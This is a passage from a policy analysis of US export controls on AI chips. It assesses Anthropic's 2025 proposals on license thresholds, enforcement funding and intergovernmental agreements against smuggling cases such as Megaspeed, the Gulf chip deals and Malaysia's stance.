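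Anthropic could answer that smugglers adapt. Before the rule, a company in Singapore could order any quantity, so it had no reason to divide a purchase among thirty front companies. Once large orders needed a license, the exception would have become the easiest way to buy chips without one. This argument is good, but past cases cannot confirm it because the exception never came into use.

### Later estimates and prosecutions

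In a 2025 report, the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly. To move 140,000 H100s through the exception in one year, smugglers would have needed 83 shell companies at the original threshold and 280 at a threshold of 500, and they could set up either number in a trade worth billions of dollars.

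American prosecutors have since brought more cases. In a joint statement on November 16, 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) reported that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. These are allegations, and the statement did not break the total down by case. But even a $2 billion total would average more than $300 million per investigation, about eight times the license-free allowance. Some of the six may be far smaller, and a small scheme could fit under almost any threshold.

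The same problem arises with research institutions. Yang (2026) reported in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that Chinese universities under American restrictions had acquired Nvidia chips. The exception did not cover Chinese universities, so a front company buying for one would have broken the rules whether the threshold was 1,700 chips or 500. A laboratory may also need only a few dozen chips, and any threshold high enough to be useful to legitimate universities would allow an order of that size without a license.

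### Megaspeed

The largest known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and writes that some of the chips "may have been sent to China". The joint statement mentions no charges against the company.

According to the two departments, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean law enforcement officials and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

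A week before the joint statement, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the Commerce Department had stopped its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). The departments said their statement would correct inaccurate reporting, but it did not mention the lawyer or give dates for anything the investigators did after June 2025. The two versions may describe the same events, since a handover to the Justice Department could look like a halt at Commerce.

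Lowering the threshold would not have affected sales this large. The reported $12 billion is 300 times the value of one license-free allowance. At Anthropic's price, it would buy about 510,000 H100s, far more than the roughly 320,000 that even a national validated end user could have held in one country by 2027. Under the Diffusion Rule, Megaspeed would have had to apply for that status or for ordinary licenses, and BIS could have refused. As a national validated end user, it would also have had to send BIS its chip inventory and a list of its customers twice a year. Those reports might have exposed missing chips or Chinese customers much earlier, if Megaspeed had reported honestly or someone had checked.

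### More money for enforcement

Anthropic's third request was for more funding for BIS and better resources for analysis and monitoring. It named no amount and suggested a thorough assessment of what the bureau could already do. Anthropic wrote that shell companies exploited American agencies' limited capacity and poor coordination with each other.

This request and the lower threshold depended on each other. A lower threshold would have produced more license applications, and without extra staff BIS would have had to review them more slowly or less carefully. The original exception also needed staff, because certificates from thirty new companies with the same address or director would have been a strong warning only if an analyst compared them.

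The government says enforcement has improved. In their joint statement, Commerce and Justice claimed an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties across export control cases compared with the Biden administration. But a few large settlements can produce such an increase, so the figure is a poor measure of how many suspicious sales BIS can investigate.

The Megaspeed case suggests that a larger budget would solve only part of the problem. BIS had suspicions in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for records until May 2025. Hiring more investigators would have helped if BIS was short of them, but would have made little difference if senior officials ignored warnings or gave way to a company's lawyer, as the critics allege.

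BIS has also suspended a rule that would help against some front companies. The rule, issued in September 2025, extended restrictions on certain blacklisted companies to their affiliates, making it harder for those companies to buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The suspension began that November, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs it until January 10, 2027. Even in force, the rule would depend on somebody discovering that the companies were related.

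Hidden ownership matters even more under the November 2026 controls. In countries where exports need no license, one shell company with a well-hidden Chinese owner could now buy as many chips without a license as thirty could have under the Diffusion Rule. BIS requires chip exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, so much of the checking is left to companies that want to make the sale.

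Location checks would avoid the question of ownership by testing where a chip is. In one common design, a server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a digital signature that no other device can produce. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the time until the answer arrives sets a maximum distance. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, then:

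(10 × 200) ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometers

A fast response shows that the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of Singapore, which rules out China. A slow response doesn't show that the chip is elsewhere, because networks often add delays. A smuggler can also disconnect a chip, but if 1,700 chips stopped responding soon after delivery, BIS would know which buyer to visit. The method would work equally well whether smugglers used one shell company or a hundred, though it could not detect Chinese companies renting the chips remotely.

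The chip-tracking bill that Anthropic supports was still before Congress in September 2026.

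## Agreements between governments as a condition for chips

In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic proposed that countries "at high-risk for chip smuggling" be required to comply with a government-to-government agreement before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. The agreement would oblige each country to align its export controls with American ones, take security measures against smuggling to China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.

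The Diffusion Rule already provided for agreements, as Anthropic acknowledged, but only as an optional way to double the country cap. The State and Commerce Departments would lead the talks. A company could also prompt talks by asking for more than the cap in its license application and naming the foreign officials BIS should contact.

### A requirement and an offer

Anthropic described the idea differently in each of its three 2025 texts:

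| Text | Must the government sign? | What it gets for signing | What it must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, January | No | Up to twice the country cap | Protect chips in line with US security interests |
| Anthropic's submission, March | Yes, if high-risk and above 50,000 chips | Permission to host them | Align export controls, act against smuggling, keep companies away from the Chinese military |
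| Anthropic's comment, April 29 | Yes, on the same terms | The same permission; for Tier 2 countries, possibly more chips or a higher tier | The same, and act against remote access from China |
| Anthropic's blog post, April 30 | Not mentioned | More chips for Tier 2 countries with secure data centers | Prevent smuggling and align technology controls |

In April, Anthropic added remote access to its proposal. This was a large addition because the company was asking other governments to restrict something the United States itself mostly allowed until November 2026.

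The offer in the April comment could have given countries much more than a doubled cap, because buyers in Tier 1 countries faced no limit. But BIS had chosen the Tier 1 countries because their governments had taken measures against diversion and their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the shared security interests of the United States and its allies. A government could agree to take such measures, but it could hardly promise how its companies would use AI.

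Anthropic's blog post left out the requirement, which foreign governments would have cared about most. Anyone who read only the post would have thought the proposal was a concession to Tier 2 countries. The post was a short summary, so the omission may not have been deliberate.

Agreements would not have replaced licensing in any of these versions. Anthropic's April comment called a worldwide license requirement "crucial" for keeping chips away from the wrong buyers. Even after a government had signed, each large buyer would still have needed a license or approval as a validated end user, and BIS could have refused a suspicious buyer.

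### A country that wants 80,000 chips

Suppose buyers in a Tier 2 country wanted 80,000 H100s in total. Under the Diffusion Rule, an agreement between their government and the United States would have mattered only if the buyers relied on ordinary licenses. In that case, BIS would have presumed approval for the first 50,000 chips and refused the other 30,000, unless the government signed an agreement and BIS raised the country's cap to 100,000.

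The buyers could have avoided the cap if one of them became a national validated end user. BIS set a limit for each such firm that rose in steps, and by the third quarter of 2025 it was 1,266,000,000 TPP:

1,266,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 80,100 H100s

A single approved firm could therefore have held all 80,000 chips within months without its government signing any agreement. An American cloud company with universal status could have done the same if it owned at least 1.14 million chips worldwide, since 80,000 is 7 percent of that.

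Anthropic's proposal would have changed nothing for low-risk countries. The government of a high-risk country would have had to sign an agreement before the country exceeded 50,000 chips, whoever owned them. This would mainly have affected companies that BIS had already vetted. An American cloud company needed only BIS's approval under the rule, but under Anthropic's proposal it would also have had to wait for the host government to sign.

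That reading assumes Anthropic meant a national total. "Data centers with more than 50,000 chips" could also mean individual sites, in which case the country could have built two data centers with 40,000 chips each without an agreement. Anthropic also counted chips rather than TPP. If it meant the number literally, a country could have doubled its compute under the same limit by waiting for newer chips.

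### What only a government can do

A chip seller can question a customer and refuse to supply it, and BIS can fine the seller or blacklist the customer. But neither can search a building in Jakarta or open a crate in a Malaysian port without local help.

*Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) describes two recent examples involving local authorities. Indonesian officials raided the local subsidiary of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, in an inquiry the FBI had requested. They found unused server racks without graphics chips, which suggests that the chips were never installed there. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether imported chips had been re-exported and, if so, whether lawfully.

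Customs officers enforce local law, so a Malaysian officer cannot seize a shipment to China just because it breaks an American regulation. Malaysia addressed this in July 2025 by requiring a permit and 30 days' notice for exports of American AI chips, including chips that only pass through the country.

Singapore has its own controls on sensitive goods, but its government has said it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls. Its best-known chip case, involving $390 million worth of servers, is a fraud case, according to the press report that Anthropic cited. Fraud requires deception, so prosecutors would have had a much harder time if the seller had known the servers were going to China. If Singapore had aligned its controls with American ones, as Anthropic proposed, the export itself could have been an offense.

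Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore all took these steps without the kind of agreement Anthropic proposed. Such an agreement could have added routine checks. Indonesian officials found the empty racks long after the racks should have been filled, whereas an inspection within weeks of delivery might have shown that the chips were missing.

Malaysia's experience also suggests that signing an agreement may not be enough to remove the risk of diversion. In October 2025 it signed a trade agreement with the United States that included cooperation on export controls. A year later, BIS still put Malaysia on its list of countries with an unacceptable risk of diversion. However, the agreement mainly concerned tariffs, so Malaysia did not stand to gain chips by keeping its promises.

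### What Anthropic left open

Anthropic gave no list of high-risk countries and no test for choosing them. Tier 2 would have been a poor substitute because it grouped Singapore with Portugal. Relying on smuggling cases alone would also mislead, since a country that prosecutes smugglers has more cases than one that ignores them. The five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) make a plausible first list, but most are large data center markets or trading hubs, where some diversion is likely however hard the government works to prevent it.

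Anthropic did not explain how the United States would check that a government was complying with its agreement. New export laws would be easy to confirm. It would be harder to tell whether customs officers enforced them, and harder still to establish that no company in the country worked with the Chinese military. Anthropic also did not say whether "working with" meant only selling weapons components or also included shipping, catering and university research.

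The proposal also lacked a penalty for breaking an agreement. The obvious one is to stop deliveries, but this threat weakens as chips arrive. A country that already has its 80,000 chips loses only future upgrades. The United States could keep more leverage by releasing the last 30,000 in batches and inspecting the data centers before each batch, though this would slow construction.

### The Gulf deals

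The Trump administration soon negotiated agreements of its own. In May 2025, the same week BIS announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, President Trump visited Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where governments and companies announced very large AI projects.

According to a White House fact sheet, the Emirates promised to bring their national security regulations closer to American ones and to protect American technology from diversion. These commitments resemble the first two duties in Anthropic's proposal. The Emirates also agreed to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. The fact sheet gave neither a number of chips nor a method of checking compliance. Reuters reported a preliminary plan for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building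 data centers in the Emirates.

The first approvals were much smaller. Microsoft said it received licenses in September 2025 to ship the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to the Emirates, or about 19,000 H100s measured by TPP. In November the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each if they met security and reporting requirements. A GB300 has at least twice the compute of an H100, so each company could buy the equivalent of more than 70,000 H100s, well above the Diffusion Rule's cap for a whole country.

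The Gulf deals show that the United States can combine an agreement between governments with licenses for individual companies, as Anthropic had proposed. They are much weaker evidence that agreements prevent smuggling. The public terms are not detailed enough for an outsider to tell what the Emirates must do, and the conditions Commerce announced in November applied to the two companies.

The investment terms have little to do with smuggling. 3DTested's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* describes a deal that required a Middle Eastern country to invest a dollar in American infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own, which "effectively doubled the price of the hardware". This overstates the cost, because the investor also gets a share in an American data center. The terms also serve Anthropic's other aim of keeping AI infrastructure in the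 United States. Anthropic's April comment suggested coordinating agreements with the administration's America First Investment Policy, which promised faster approval for investors from friendly countries that kept their distance from China.

### Exporting whole systems

In July 2025 the administration also created the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American chips, data center equipment, models and applications. Groups of companies propose the packages and can get government help with financing. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department invited proposals in March 2026 and describes the program as one half of a policy that also tightens access to chips.

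The program rewards companies for selling abroad. It does not require the host government to change its laws, although export controls still apply to the chips in a package. An American company that runs a foreign data center can watch its own equipment closely, so the program may reduce smuggling from those sites. It would not help customs officers find chips that another importer bought.

### The draft rule of early 2026

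For a few weeks in 2026, the administration considered making agreements part of a worldwide system again. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported on March 6 that Commerce officials had drafted regulations requiring companies to get American permission for virtually all AI chip exports. BIS withdrew the draft rule on March 13. An administration official confirmed that a draft had existed but called the discussions preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

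The official did not confirm the details, which come from a document that Reuters saw and Republic World (2026) summarizes. Foreign firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed government-to-government assurances. For 200,000 chips or more, the United States might have required foreign countries to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees. 3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* gives a somewhat different account, in which the largest clusters required assurances between governments and buyers of medium-sized ones had to accept inspections by American officials.

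On either account, the draft would have gone beyond the Diffusion Rule, which let buyers get chips even if their government declined to sign an agreement. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* notes that the rule also never required anyone to invest in the United States. The inspections would have filled one of the gaps in Anthropic's proposal.

Some members of Congress called for strict conditions but did not mention agreements between governments. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to impose "robust security guardrails on overseas data centers" and to keep most of the computing infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States. They also called the Diffusion Rule overly complicated. BIS can impose such guardrails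 directly on companies, faster than diplomats can negotiate even an informal agreement.

### Delay, favors and sovereignty

Agreements can be too slow. Six months passed between the Emirati announcement and the approval for G42, even though both presidents had backed the deal. If powerful AI could arrive by late 2026, as Anthropic expected in April 2025, six months was about a third of the time available. The Diffusion Rule's list of countries that had given assurances was still empty in July 2025, according to the copy in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025). This is weak evidence of how long talks would take, because BIS had stopped enforcing the rule two months earlier.

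Anthropic could answer that most countries would never have needed an agreement, since few want more than 50,000 chips. It could also accept delay more easily than most, as it wanted the largest clusters built in the United States anyway. Delay would have harmed American cloud companies, which could meet every security condition and still be unable to expand because a foreign parliament had not changed its export law.

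During that wait, a government might look for Chinese chips instead. Huawei's low output makes that threat weak for now, but the third duty in Anthropic's proposal would strengthen it over time, because that duty covers a country's other business with China. A government willing to guard American chips might still refuse to police all its companies' dealings with the Chinese military.

Individual deals also make it easier for officials to do favors. The Diffusion Rule set the same public cap for every Tier 2 country. Under Anthropic's proposal, officials would have decided which countries were high-risk and when each had done enough, and they could have been more lenient with a government that had money to invest in America than with a poorer one that had better customs checks. Anthropic could have reduced this risk by proposing published criteria and a standard text, which its plan neither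 included nor ruled out.

Partner countries had already objected to the Diffusion Rule's ranking of countries. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the rule "sweeping" and "interventionist" because it governed where foreign buyers could use chips and how they had to secure them. A compulsory agreement would have interfered more in a country's own affairs by requiring its government to pass particular laws.

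On December 1, 2026, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that US companies export the chips they make there only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). But he said it would not accept any condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He said those decisions were for private companies, not the government.

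The condition Anwar described covers chips made in Malaysia, while Anthropic was concerned with chips going into data centers. But his position would make the third duty in Anthropic's proposal very hard for Malaysia to accept, since that duty requires a government to control what its private companies do with China. The first two duties look easier to accept. Malaysia already requires permits for chip exports, and Thailand's vice minister for commerce said in November that the country did not want to become a hub for sending American chips to China and would examine data centers more closely.

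Anwar also said that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries, and he mentioned a $15 billion Google project. The United States therefore has considerable leverage over Malaysia and could probably get it to sign an agreement covering only smuggling. Routine inspections would still depend on Malaysian officials, who would have to keep checking chips after the data centers opened.
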